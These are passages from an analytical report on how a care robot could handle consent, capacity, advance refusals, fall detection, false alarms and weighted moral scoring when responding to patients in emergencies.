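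The protection does not cover negligence, so it would not help if the robot pressed hard enough to break a bone, and a valid advance refusal overrides it. The carer must also consider whether a less restrictive act would achieve the same purpose, and whether and when the patient is likely to regain capacity. The robot can therefore stop the bleeding now, but a decision that can safely wait until the patient wakes should usually wait.

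Section 5 also fits robots badly, because it protects "a person" with reasonable beliefs. The robot's owner or supervisor would have to claim that protection instead, and it is unclear whether they could hold a reasonable belief about a patient they had never seen. They might argue that it was reasonable to trust the robot's sensors, but that would depend on how well the sensors had been tested.

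### Refusals made in advance

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an adult with capacity can refuse a specified treatment in advance, in case they later lack the capacity to refuse it. If this advance decision is valid and applicable, it binds carers just as a refusal made with capacity at the time of treatment would, even if everyone present thinks the treatment would be in the patient's best interests.

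An advance decision to refuse treatment is invalid if the patient withdrew it while they had capacity, later gave someone else authority over the same treatment, or did anything else clearly inconsistent with it. It does not apply if the treatment or circumstances differ from those specified, or if there are reasonable grounds to think that something the patient did not anticipate would have changed their mind. The refusal can be oral unless it covers life-sustaining treatment, in which case it must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk.

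These formalities matter in practice. Ruck Keene describes a man, D, who was frightened before cancer surgery and gave his sister-in-law a signed letter refusing invasive treatment if it would only prolong a much reduced life. He then suffered severe brain damage. The letter was not a binding refusal because it had no witness. In another case, XB, a patient with motor neurone disease who could communicate only by moving his eyes, had refused treatment on a form from the internet. A professional had filled in the form's "valid until" box without asking him. The case reached a judge a few days before that date, and the judge decided that XB had never meant to set a time limit. A program that read the form literally would have treated his refusal as expired after that date.

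The right response is less clear when a patient who has lost capacity seems to change their mind about refusing treatment. Under one reading of the Act, nothing the patient says or does after losing capacity counts. This rule is simple to apply, but Ruck Keene points out that it could oblige doctors to withhold treatment from someone who is begging for it. In a 2021 case, Re PW, the judge decided that later words and actions can count if they are clearly inconsistent with the refusal remaining the patient's fixed decision. In an earlier case, a judge had thought that fleeting remarks about accepting treatment would not be enough. A robot that had only just met the patient would have difficulty judging which remarks were fleeting.

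The robot also cannot establish that a refusal is valid by reading the document. In a 2025 ruling that Ruck Keene quotes, the judge said a clinician is unlikely to know from the document alone whether the patient has withdrawn the refusal, and advised clinicians to ask family or friends. But ignoring a valid refusal is unlawful. A hospital trust paid £45,000 to the family of Brenda Grant after artificially feeding her for 22 months against the terms of her advance decision.

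The liability rules overlap. A carer who treats the patient is protected from liability unless *satisfied* that a valid and applicable refusal exists, and a carer who withholds treatment is protected if they *reasonably believe* that one exists. A carer who reasonably believes there is a refusal but is not satisfied of it therefore seems to be protected either way. A human carer can judge each case, but a program must return one answer, so its designer has to decide in advance what the robot will do in such cases. Treating is the safer default in an emergency, because staff can stop a treatment later but cannot reverse a death. The Act also allows life-sustaining treatment while a court is considering a disputed refusal. Ruck Keene adds that doubts about a refusal need real grounds, and that discomfort with the patient's choice is not enough.

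### Who decides, and by what standard

In England and Wales, a person with capacity can sign a lasting power of attorney, which lets a chosen attorney make decisions about their care if they lose capacity. A court can also appoint a deputy to make these decisions. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an attorney must act in the patient's best interests and can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it. Spouses and adult children do not automatically have authority to decide for the patient. A robot should therefore be told whose instructions count before an emergency starts, since a relative in the room may sound as certain as an attorney.

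There are two competing standards for decisions about a patient who left no binding refusal. Under the best-interests standard, the decision-maker does what is best for the patient, all things considered. Under substituted judgement, the decision-maker does what the patient would have chosen if able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. Someone can accept an answer to the factual question and still reject the moral claim, for instance because the patient would have chosen something terrible out of misplaced guilt.

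In English law, the best-interests standard is close to substituted judgement. Anyone deciding on a patient's best interests must consider the patient's past and present wishes, the beliefs and values that would have influenced the patient's decision, and, where practicable, the views of carers and attorneys. However, the decision-maker can give other factors more weight, whereas under strict substituted judgement the patient's wishes, beliefs and values would determine the decision.

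Some disability-rights advocates object to both standards. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states should replace substitute decision-making with support for people's own decisions. Other adults may make choices that strangers think are bad for them, so it seems discriminatory to deny someone this freedom because of a disability. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee would replace best interests with the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

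But an unconscious patient cannot use support, and someone has to act before the bleeding becomes dangerous. The committee seems to concede this in its fallback, since interpreting a silent person's will is also a decision by someone else. In practice, the fallback would mainly change what the decision-maker tries to find out. The objection is stronger for patients who can say what they want but fail the capacity test. Under the Act, a carer must help them decide and consider their wishes, but may still override them.

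In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) gave such patients' words more legal weight, though about confinement, not treatment. The court held that people who lack capacity to decide where they live may still give or withhold "valid consent" to living under restrictions, if they understand their situation well enough to know and communicate whether they are happy with it. If there is serious doubt about their feelings, nobody should infer consent. In this report's terms, such "valid consent" is closer to assent than to consent. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, note that an objection will also usually be decisive if the objective circumstances point to detention.

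Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reported that three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", although it might seem to be a victory for Article 12. If a resident's contentment counts as consent, the law no longer considers the resident deprived of liberty, and the resident loses safeguards such as the right to have a court review the detention. A robot that treated every cheerful "yes" as consent could remove protection in a similar way.

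The ruling also overturned a test that the same court had set in 2014, which shows that law written into software can become outdated. The code of practice for the Mental Capacity Act dates from 2007 and has never been updated, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, which advises professionals to depart from the code where later cases have superseded it. A robot programmed from the official code would follow some rules that no longer apply.

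### Five consent states

These rules can be turned into a procedure that ends in one of five consent states. Nobody has tested the version sketched below on a robot. Each state applies to a specific patient and a specific act, since the same person can refuse a transfusion but accept a bandage.

1. If someone may be in danger, call staff at once, without waiting for the patient to agree.
2. Tell the patient what you propose to do and ask. If there is no answer, ask again and touch the patient's shoulder.
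3. If the patient answers, assume capacity unless there is a reason to doubt it. If there is, explain more simply and check the four abilities for this decision. With capacity, a yes is *valid consent* and a no is *valid refusal*.
4. If the patient lacks capacity, look for an advance refusal that covers this act. If a clinician has checked it and found it binding, the state is again *valid refusal*.
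5. Otherwise, look for other evidence of what the patient wants, including what they are saying or doing now, and contact any attorney if there is time. The state is *incapable with known wishes* if this turns something up and *incapable with unknown wishes* if it does not.
6. If the robot cannot tell whether the patient has capacity, the state is *unknown*.

| Consent state | Calling help | Touching | First aid | Medication |
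|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid consent | Yes | As agreed | As agreed | Only prescribed medicine that the patient agrees to take |
| Valid refusal | Yes, and report the refusal | Not for the refused act | Not if refused | Not if refused |
| Incapable, known wishes | Yes | In line with the wishes, and never by force | In line with the wishes; staff decide on any exception | Only if a clinician decides |
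| Incapable, unknown wishes | Yes | As far as first aid needs it | Yes, if waiting would cause harm | Only if a clinician decides |
| Unknown | Yes | Lightly, to check for a response | Only if it cannot wait, and stop if the patient objects | No |

Calling for help comes first because it commits the patient to very little and brings someone who can correct the robot's mistakes. A rule that required the patient's assent could block the call when the patient was unable to give it. Refusal by a patient who is capable of deciding is harder to deal with. In a care home, the staff already look after the patient, so alerting them does little to override the refusal. In a private home, a robot that calls an ambulance after a capable adult has refused one brings strangers into the house against that person's wishes.

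The table sets stricter rules for medication than for first aid. If the patient wakes and objects, the robot can remove a dressing but not a swallowed tablet. An unconscious patient could also choke on a tablet, and the right dose depends on allergies and other medicines, which the robot may not know about.

The unconscious patient is a fairly easy case for this procedure. The robot calls staff as it sets off, speaks to the patient, touches a shoulder and gets no response (how reliably it can detect this depends on its sensors). It also searches the patient's record, which it can do on the way to avoid a delay at the bedside. With the earlier illustrative figures, the patient's chance of survival falls by 0.03 a minute, so a ten-second delay would lower it by 0.005. If the search finds nothing, the patient's state is incapable with unknown wishes. The robot should then press on the wound,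 because doing so could prevent serious harm, it can stop at any time, and nearly everyone would want it. If the patient wakes and can follow an explanation, the robot has to ask for consent to continue.

Now suppose the record contains an advance refusal of blood transfusions. The refusal does not apply to the dressing, so the robot does the same as before and tells the staff about the document. If a program recorded the document only as "refuses treatment", the robot would withhold the dressing and let the patient bleed.

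A refusal of resuscitation is harder to handle when the patient's heart has stopped and the robot can give chest compressions. If a clinician has already confirmed that the refusal is binding and applies in this situation, the robot should not start compressions, but it can still call staff and stay with the patient. If it has only a scanned letter like D's, it should start compressions and send the letter to staff, who can consider it as evidence of the patient's wishes. With this default, the robot will sometimes resuscitate a person who had validly refused. A care home can make this less common by checking residents' documents when they move in and whenever a resident or relative reports a change.

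In another variant, the patient is awake but confused. She has a cut on her arm, thinks the robot is a burglar and tells it to go away. If she cannot follow even a simple explanation of the dressing, her "no" is not a valid refusal, but anyone who decides for her must still consider it as her present wish. For a shallow cut, that wish should probably prevail. The robot can back off, leave the dressing within her reach and wait for a nurse she recognises.

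If she is bleeding heavily, the law allows more. Under the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, restraint includes pulling someone away from a road. A carer may restrain a patient who lacks capacity if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and if it is proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is. A nurse might therefore hold her arm still for a minute. A robot should not necessarily do the same, because whether force is proportionate depends on the patient's fear and frailty as well as her blood loss, and a struggle with a machine could injure her. The table therefore rules out force by the robot and leaves the decision to staff. If no staff can come, a patient whom a nurse would have saved might bleed to death even though the robot could have helped.

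### Predicting what the patient would have wanted

Most patients in the state "incapable with unknown wishes" had wishes but never wrote them down. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments, notes that most people make no advance directive and that existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises. Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative.

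Surrogates are not very good at predicting what patients would choose. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed studies in which patients chose between treatments in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to predict the choices. The surrogates were wrong about a third of the time. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) put surrogates' accuracy only slightly above chance when the medical evidence does not favour one treatment. Many surrogates also find the responsibility distressing.

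In 2014, Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatment they would want in various imagined situations. They would then fit a statistical model of how the answers vary with these characteristics. When a patient lost capacity, doctors would enter that person's characteristics and receive the probability that the patient would choose each treatment.

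Earp and colleagues illustrate the idea with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue. A predictor might indicate that most young women with her background would not. Even if that is true, it may be the wrong kind of reason for stopping. Critics argue that respecting S means deciding based on her own values, not on what other women her age would choose. Such a predictor would also be wrong about people with unusual views.

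Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. They would take a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and train it further on material by or about one patient. This could include emails, medical records, answers to questionnaires about treatment and, with permission, transcripts of conversations with doctors. Developers could give the medical material more influence by exposing the model to it more often during training. The model would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how they would want others to make the decision, and how certain they would be. For S, it might predict that she would want the feeding to continue, although most women like her would not.

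No complete P4 exists yet. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report on a similar prototype that uses somewhat different machine-learning methods. Its developers include Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had earlier criticised the P4 proposal as too optimistic. The prototype's mean accuracy was up to 70.6%, only a few percentage points above the surrogates' two-thirds, but the questions and patients differed, so the figures are only loosely comparable. Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model, given interviews with people, predicted a wide range of their attitudes about 85% as accurately as the same people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is encouraging, but attitudes in general may be easier to predict than choices about one's own death.

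Validating the predictors is a deeper problem than their current scores. An unconscious patient cannot say whether a prediction is right, and if doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask afterwards. A patient who recovers can be asked, but the illness may have changed their mind. Researchers therefore test predictors against healthy people's answers about imagined situations, as they did with surrogates. This allows a fair comparison, but it does not show that either method predicts what people would want when they are ill. Earp and colleagues reply that every method has the same uncertainty, including a relative's guess, and that it is sensible to compare the available methods. This seems a good reason to do the research, but a weaker reason to let a prediction decide, since a relative can explain their guess and answer questions about it.

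Critics also note that language models can change their answers when someone rewords a question. Earp and colleagues agree, but reply that rewording can sway people too and that developers can test models for this. Another objection is that patients care about how others decide for them as well as about the result. Some might prefer a daughter's mistaken guess to a program's correct one. A P4 might be able to predict that preference too, but this would probably not reassure a patient who objects to prediction.

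For simple first aid, a predictor of this quality would be worse than useless. Suppose that 2% of patients would refuse a dressing on a bleeding wound, and that a predictor is right 70% of the time both for people who would refuse and for people who would accept. Among 1,000 patients, it correctly identifies 14 of the 20 who would refuse, but it also predicts refusal for 294 of the 980 who would accept. When it predicts refusal, the chance that the patient really would refuse is

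14 / (14 + 294) ≈ 0.045

A robot that followed the prediction would leave about 21 willing patients bleeding for each unwilling patient whose wishes it respected. The figures are illustrative, but the problem arises whenever few people would refuse. Earp and colleagues intend their predictor for decisions in which the best treatment is unclear, such as whether to continue S's feeding. Families and doctors usually have days to make such decisions, and a care robot would at most supply some of the data.

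### Using a companion robot's conversations

A robot such as Sava, which talks with people who have mild cognitive impairment, might record the remarks that a P4 needs. A resident might tell it things her relatives may never have heard, such as what frightens her about hospitals or how she felt about her husband's last months.

There are good reasons not to use such records without her permission. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, lists people's lack of control over their own data among the concerns to settle before anyone introduces these robots. Tamir argues that humanlike robots gain trust partly through deception, since a user may believe the machine cares about them. The resident may have thought she was confiding in a friend. Earp and colleagues prefer the patient's own permission but would accept a surrogate's if necessary.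 That seems too permissive for private conversations, because the surrogate may be one of the people she complained about.

The records could also mislead. If a lonely person says one evening that she would rather be dead, she has not thereby refused antibiotics. She may also say what she thinks the robot wants to hear, and a robot that keeps cheering her up will record more cheerful remarks. A model trained on these conversations would learn partly from remarks that the robot had influenced.

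Under English law, a patient's recorded remarks are evidence of her past wishes, so anyone deciding what is in her best interests should consider them if they can reasonably find them. The remarks cannot serve as an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment, which must be written, signed and witnessed. But a clear enough remark might invalidate an existing refusal, since the judge in Re PW held that words can count towards doing so. If she signed a refusal in March and told the robot in June that she now wanted doctors to try everything, a court might find the document invalid. Deleting the recording would protect her privacy but could destroy the only evidence that she had changed her mind.

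The conversations are probably best used while she still has capacity. Earp and colleagues (2026) discuss the suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. With her agreement, the robot could draft one from what she had said, and a nurse could go through it with her. She could strike out whatever was wrong and sign the rest before a witness if she wanted it to bind her doctors.

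## Detecting urgency and inability to consent

To follow the consent procedure, a robot has to infer whether someone is in danger, whether the patient can answer, and whether the patient has the capacity to decide. It usually infers these from a few seconds of images, sound and movement data. A typical system looks for a fall, measures breathing and pulse, asks a question, and interprets the answer or the silence. An early mistake can cause the system to miss the emergency altogether, because it never asks the question if it doesn't detect the fall.

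### Falls in the laboratory and at home

Many people who fall can't get up without help. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) cites a study of people over 90 in which about 80% of those who fell were unable to get up unaided at least once, and three in ten of these lay on the floor for an hour or more. Care staff also miss many falls. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, a study of patients with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, routine reporting picked up only 28.4% of the falls that video confirmed.

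Most automatic fall detectors learn from falls that volunteers stage, because recording 100 real ones takes an estimated 100,000 days of monitoring. In *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026) trained six programs on staged falls, using data from motion sensors worn at the waist, and tested them on real falls. They scored each program by F1, which combines the share of falls it detects with the share of its alarms that are real, and has a maximum of 1. Five of the six scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on staged falls but only 0.37 to 0.62 on real ones, and four of those five detected fewer than half of the real falls. The sixth program, which used the force of the impact in physical units, dropped only from 0.74 to 0.67.

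Part of the reason seems to be that volunteers hit the floor hard, while real falls vary more in force. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) also reports that phone and watch detectors struggle with soft falls. A patient who loses consciousness in an armchair and slides to the floor might fall this softly.

At home, false alarms are a second problem. Junca and Junca tested two conventional detectors that had caught 94% and 100% of test falls in a laboratory. In an occupied room, the detectors raised 23.9 and 14.2 false alarms a day respectively. A general-purpose language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged short clips from a thermal camera in the same room. It raised no false alarms in 76 hours of ordinary life, but caught only 4 of the 9 staged falls visible to the camera, largely because it had been instructed that a person going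 out of view is not a fall. Without that instruction, it caught all nine but also classified two deliberate lie-downs as falls. The trial was small and limited to one room, and Junca and Junca work for the company developing the monitor.

The model detected no fall in any of the 22 clips that began with a person already on the floor after a fall, a result that matters particularly for the two-patient case. Its instructions were to check whether an upright person had collapsed, so someone who was simply lying there did not meet the criterion. A robot that enters a room after the patient has collapsed would need a separate test for people lying in unusual places.

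### Vital signs and responsiveness

Robots can estimate pulse and breathing without touching the patient. Software can find the pulse in a video because each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, and a radar or 3D camera can track the chest as it rises and falls. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) tested several such methods for the Triage Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which robots find and assess simulated casualties. The skin-colour method often failed without a clear view of skin. The team also found that a neural network, which had at first seemed to do better, tended to report 72 to 78 beats per minute whatever the true rate.

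That error is more dangerous than a missing reading. Nurses using the Emergency Severity Index reconsider a patient's level when they see certain signs, including a heart rate above 100, which a patient who is losing blood may well have. This program would report a healthy pulse for that patient, and nothing would show the robot that the reading was wrong. The team later used radar, which worked when people sat still but lost the heartbeat when they moved, so the robot asked casualties through a loudspeaker to keep still.

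The technology has improved since then. In November 2026 a University of Maryland team, RoboScout, won the challenge's final with drones and robot dogs. It also won an award for accurate vital signs (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*). The team and its medics found every casualty, while medics without robots found about half (Infobae, 2026, *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones*). People still steered the robots for almost 40% of each run, and the casualties were volunteers with painted wounds. DARPA's programme manager said the models still need checking on data from real trauma patients (UA.News, *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*).

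First responders often use the AVPU scale to check whether a patient can respond, which pulse and breathing don't establish. Its four levels are alert, responsive to voice, responsive to pain, and unresponsive. The responder looks at the patient, then speaks, and applies a painful stimulus, such as a firm squeeze of the shoulder muscle, only if speaking has no effect. A robot could do the first two steps but should probably skip the painful stimulus, because it could injure a frail patient. Skipping it makes little difference to the order of treatment, because the Emergency Severity Index puts patients who react only to pain at level 1, along with those who don't react at all.

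Even the first two steps are hard in the field. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) reports on an earlier round of the DARPA challenge with 20 casualties. The robots judged whether each casualty's eyes were open, whether the casualty moved normally and whether the casualty spoke normally. They were right in 8, 8 and 7 of 19 attempts, respectively. Most of these judgements came from a network of probabilities supplied by medical experts rather than from observing the sign itself. The vision software alone had given a result for the eyes only once and never for movement. The network assumed, for instance, a 70% chance of closed eyes in someone with a head wound. Such inferences are a reasonable way to rank casualties when data are missing, but they are weak evidence that a particular patient cannot answer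 a question about consent.

The spoken check is more direct. The robot Hughes and colleagues built transcribes what the casualty says, and a language model judges whether it is coherent. Silence is harder to interpret because the patient may be unconscious, asleep, deaf or unwilling to talk to a machine, or may not have heard the question. During one afternoon of Junca and Junca's trial, the loudspeaker was not ready, so nobody could hear the robot ask. A program that stores only a true-or-false condition such as "userResponsive" would record the same value in all these cases. The robot should at least confirm through its own microphone that it made a sound, then try a touch or a flashing light before treating silence as a sign of unconsciousness.

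### Automated judgements of capacity

A patient who answers coherently is responsive, but may still lack the capacity to accept or refuse a particular treatment. Even doctors find this capacity hard to judge. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* notes that there is no standard procedure for assessing it in Alzheimer's disease, so physicians' assessments can differ widely.

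*Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* (Sandlin, Arze and colleagues, 2026) describes a program built to flag emergency patients aged 65 or over who might lack capacity. Its inputs included vital signs, triage level, arrival by ambulance and the main complaint. Three clinicians reviewed 2,000 records to provide reference answers and labelled 65% of them "uncertain". On 284 of the clear cases, the program ranked a patient without capacity above a patient with it about 86% of the time. But the researchers chose a threshold to limit false flags, and at that threshold the program flagged only 37 of the 134 patients without capacity, along with 7 of the 150 who had it.

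Even this result probably overstates the program's accuracy. The clinicians judged capacity from records, without speaking to the patients, and relied on some of the same signs as the program. Almost half of the test patients lacked capacity, a larger share than is likely in most settings. If only one in ten did, about 60% of the flags would be wrong at the same error rates. A robot could use such a flag as a reason to explain more simply or to fetch a nurse, but not to ignore a refusal. Sandlin and colleagues think that automating capacity assessments is unlikely to be feasible or appropriate.

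Language models do better when they work from written case summaries. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) gave three models from late 2025 summaries of 234 Turkish court cases and compared their answers with the recommendations of medical boards. The best model agreed with the boards in 86.3% of cases. A program that always recommended full guardianship for mental disorder would have agreed in 65.8%. The models did worst on guardianship for old age, disability or serious illness, which the law grants at the person's request. They matched the boards in only about 30% of these cases and often recommended the more restrictive category. The summaries left out whether the person had asked for guardianship, so the models lacked a decisive fact. The error is still worrying because it takes control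 away from people who can partly manage their own affairs.

These cases concern a person's affairs in general, whereas the robot has to determine whether this patient can decide about this dressing now. The models also used the results of examinations that specialists had already carried out, and at the bedside somebody would still have to do the examining. For now, it would be more useful for a robot to ask the patient to explain in her own words what the dressing is for, then pass her answer to a nurse.

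### Why most alarms are false

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because emergencies are rare. Suppose, as an illustration, that one monitored event in 1,000 is a real emergency. The detector catches 95% of emergencies (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 98% of harmless events (its specificity). Among 100,000 events there are 100 emergencies, of which it catches 95. There are also 99,900 harmless events, and it raises an alarm for 2% of them, which is 1,998. The share of alarms that are real is

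95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 0.045

So only about 4.5% of the alarms are real, or one in 22.

The home fall detector described in *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* comes close to these figures, with a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 98% and 0.65 false alarms a day. For someone who falls once every three months, that would mean nearly 60 false alarms for each fall. The sensitivity estimate is also uncertain because it is based on 270 seconds of fall data.

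A designer can make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but then it misses more falls. In *costream* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2025), the best program caught 75% of real falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour. With a lower threshold, it caught 94% but raised 3.41 false alarms an hour, almost ten times as many.

### How sure the robot must be

Whether 4.5% is enough depends on what the robot does next. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, B the benefit of acting if it is, and H the harm of intruding if it is not. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected value of acting is then

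pB − (1 − p)H

This is positive when pB > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

p > H / (B + H)

The threshold for p depends only on the ratio of B to H. If acting in a real emergency is worth 50 units and an unnecessary call to staff does 1 unit of harm, the robot should call when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. If the act is invasive, such as cutting away clothing to look for a wound, and does 10 units of harm when it is unnecessary, the robot should act only when p is above 10/60, or about 17%. These values are also illustrative, and someone has to choose the real ones.

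An alarm with a 4.5% chance of being real therefore justifies a call but not the invasive act. The robot should take minor, reversible steps on weak evidence and intrusive ones only on strong evidence. If the patient has validly refused an act, the formula does not apply and the act is ruled out, however high p is.

When p lies between the two thresholds, the robot can check further by asking "Are you okay?" Suppose 90% of people in a real emergency fail to give a reassuring answer, against 10% of people in a false alarm. Of the 2,093 alarms above, about 86 real ones and 200 false ones would end without reassurance. The chance that such an alarm is real rises to about 30%, which is enough for the invasive act. After a reassuring answer it falls to about 0.5%, and the robot can cancel the call. On the earlier assumption that the unconscious patient's chance of survival falls by 0.03 a minute,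 a 20-second wait lowers it by 0.01, so the robot should ask while it is moving and calling. If it can already see heavy bleeding, p is close to 1 and it has no reason to wait for an answer before pressing on the wound.

The thresholds can also shift with use. If nurses find that 21 of the last 22 calls were false, they may stop hurrying. If they respond in time to only one call in five, the benefit of calling falls from 50 to 10 and the threshold rises from 2% to 9%. An alarm with a 4.5% chance of being real would no longer justify a call. Asking the patient first can prevent this by filtering out most false alarms before they reach the staff.

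### Patients the spoken check misses

The calculation assumes that the patient can hear the question, understand it and reply. For a deaf resident who has taken out her hearing aids, silence is almost certain whether or not she is in danger, so it provides no evidence and the probability stays at 4.5%. A robot that used the average figures would raise the probability to 30% and might start cutting her clothes while she was resting.

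Aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can cause a different error. A patient may fully understand the question but produce the wrong words. A program that tests for coherent speech would count this alert person as confused. The same could happen to someone who answers in Turkish when the transcription software is set to English. Either way, the robot might wrongly classify the patient as lacking capacity and discount a clear refusal.

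For patients with dementia, the risk is a falsely reassuring answer. A woman with a broken hip may say "I'm fine" out of habit, or because she has forgotten the fall, and the robot would then cancel the call for help. The evidence on fall detectors is also weaker for this group. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* found near-perfect results in simulations with healthy participants and more modest ones in studies of people with dementia.

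The robot could question patients better by asking them to lift a hand or squeeze its gripper, showing them a picture or a written question, and playing a recording in their own language. It also needs a record of how each resident normally communicates, so that it can judge what silence or muddled speech means for that person. A care home can record this when a resident moves in, along with any advance refusal. The robot will have no such record for a stranger who collapses in the corridor, so it should be slower to draw conclusions from their silence.

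### The privacy cost of monitoring

To detect a fall, the robot has to watch and listen even when nobody has fallen. Junca and Junca's system analysed only short clips around suspicious events, but its sensors recorded all the time, and the microphone was on during ordinary conversations. Such recordings would also include visitors and care workers.

Less intrusive sensors detect fewer falls. The thermal camera shows a warm shape without a recognisable face. When Junca and Junca reduced the laboratory images from 32 × 24 pixels to 8 × 6, the share of falls that the model detected dropped from 69% to 34%. Sound also helped the model detect falls hidden by furniture or the edge of the picture. With an earlier version of the instructions, it identified 10 of 15 such falls with the soundtrack but only 5 without it.

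*A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes Dori, a teddy bear robot whose software extracts the positions of a person's joints from the camera image and uses only those coordinates. They may be enough to recognise a fall, but they don't show blood on a sleeve or the colour changes that reveal a pulse. A robot that has to judge urgency would still need the full image at some point.

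Kim and colleagues also asked 25 medical staff and 22 care workers about a man who has nearly fallen twice and lets the robot watch him in the bathroom, but not while he undresses. The medical staff tended to think that the robot should stop filming as soon as he tells it to, while the care workers were less willing to let it stop. The team based the robot's ethical settings on the care workers' judgements because the robot takes over part of their job. This reason is questionable, since neither group would be filmed undressing.

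A better default might be to grade the sensing in the same way as the response. The robot could use a coarse thermal sensor most of the time and switch on the camera and microphone only after a possible fall, though it would miss some falls. A resident with capacity can refuse any sensor in the bathroom and accept the risk of an undetected fall. While she is in there, the robot should record her status as unknown, not as safe.

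## Scoring options with weights: the Agent-Deed-Consequence formula

Once the robot has estimated how urgent each patient's condition is and whether each can consent, it has to combine these findings into one choice. A designer can program it to rate each option on several moral considerations, multiply each rating by a weight, and pick the option with the highest total. Dubljević, who posed the two-patient case, proposed a weighted score of this kind with colleagues, drawing on a psychological theory about how people judge one another's conduct.

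### The psychology behind the formula

Dubljević and Eric Racine, who studies health ethics, published the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model in 2014. According to the model, people make quick moral judgements by combining three impressions: the character and intentions of the person acting (Agent), the act itself (Deed) and its results (Consequence). These match the concerns of virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, respectively.

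The model's predictions are clearest when all three impressions agree. *Morality on the road* (2025), which applies the model to driving, contrasts a conscientious ambulance driver who drives carefully and whose patient recovers with a terrorist who kills pedestrians with his car. Mixed cases are harder, but *Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018) gives formulas for some of them, including one in which a good person does something bad with a good result and people still approve.

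The 2018 paper also reports the first direct tests of the model. The researchers wrote short stories and made each component either good or bad, which gave eight versions of each story. In one, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. The man has been either faithful or unfaithful to his wife, and he either tells her what the doctor suspects or lies. Two weeks later, either the suspicion turns out to be a false alarm, or he is ill and his wife has the first symptoms. In the other story, a jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect the passengers or to keep the jewels. He either calms the thief or cripples him with a blow, and the others on board either live or die.

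In the first experiment, 525 people rated all eight versions of the syphilis story. In the second, 786 people each rated one version of each story. The ratings ran from 1 (not at all morally acceptable) to 10. The table shows how many points the good version of each component added to the average rating.

| Component | Syphilis, first experiment | Syphilis, second experiment | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
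| Agent | 1.86 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Deed | 4.44 | 4.17 | 1.46 |
| Consequence | 0.55 | 1.21 | 2.93 |

All three components mattered in both stories, which is good evidence for the model's main claim, although only two of the team's seven original stories passed its pretests. The components' order of importance differed between the two stories. Dividing each effect in the second experiment by the total for its story gives rough weights for agent, deed and consequence of 0.28, 0.56 and 0.16 for syphilis, and 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 for the hijacking. A designer who wanted to copy human judgement would need different weights for different situations. But consequences may have had a larger effect in the hijacking because five deaths are a worse outcome than a curable infection, not because people gave consequences more weight.

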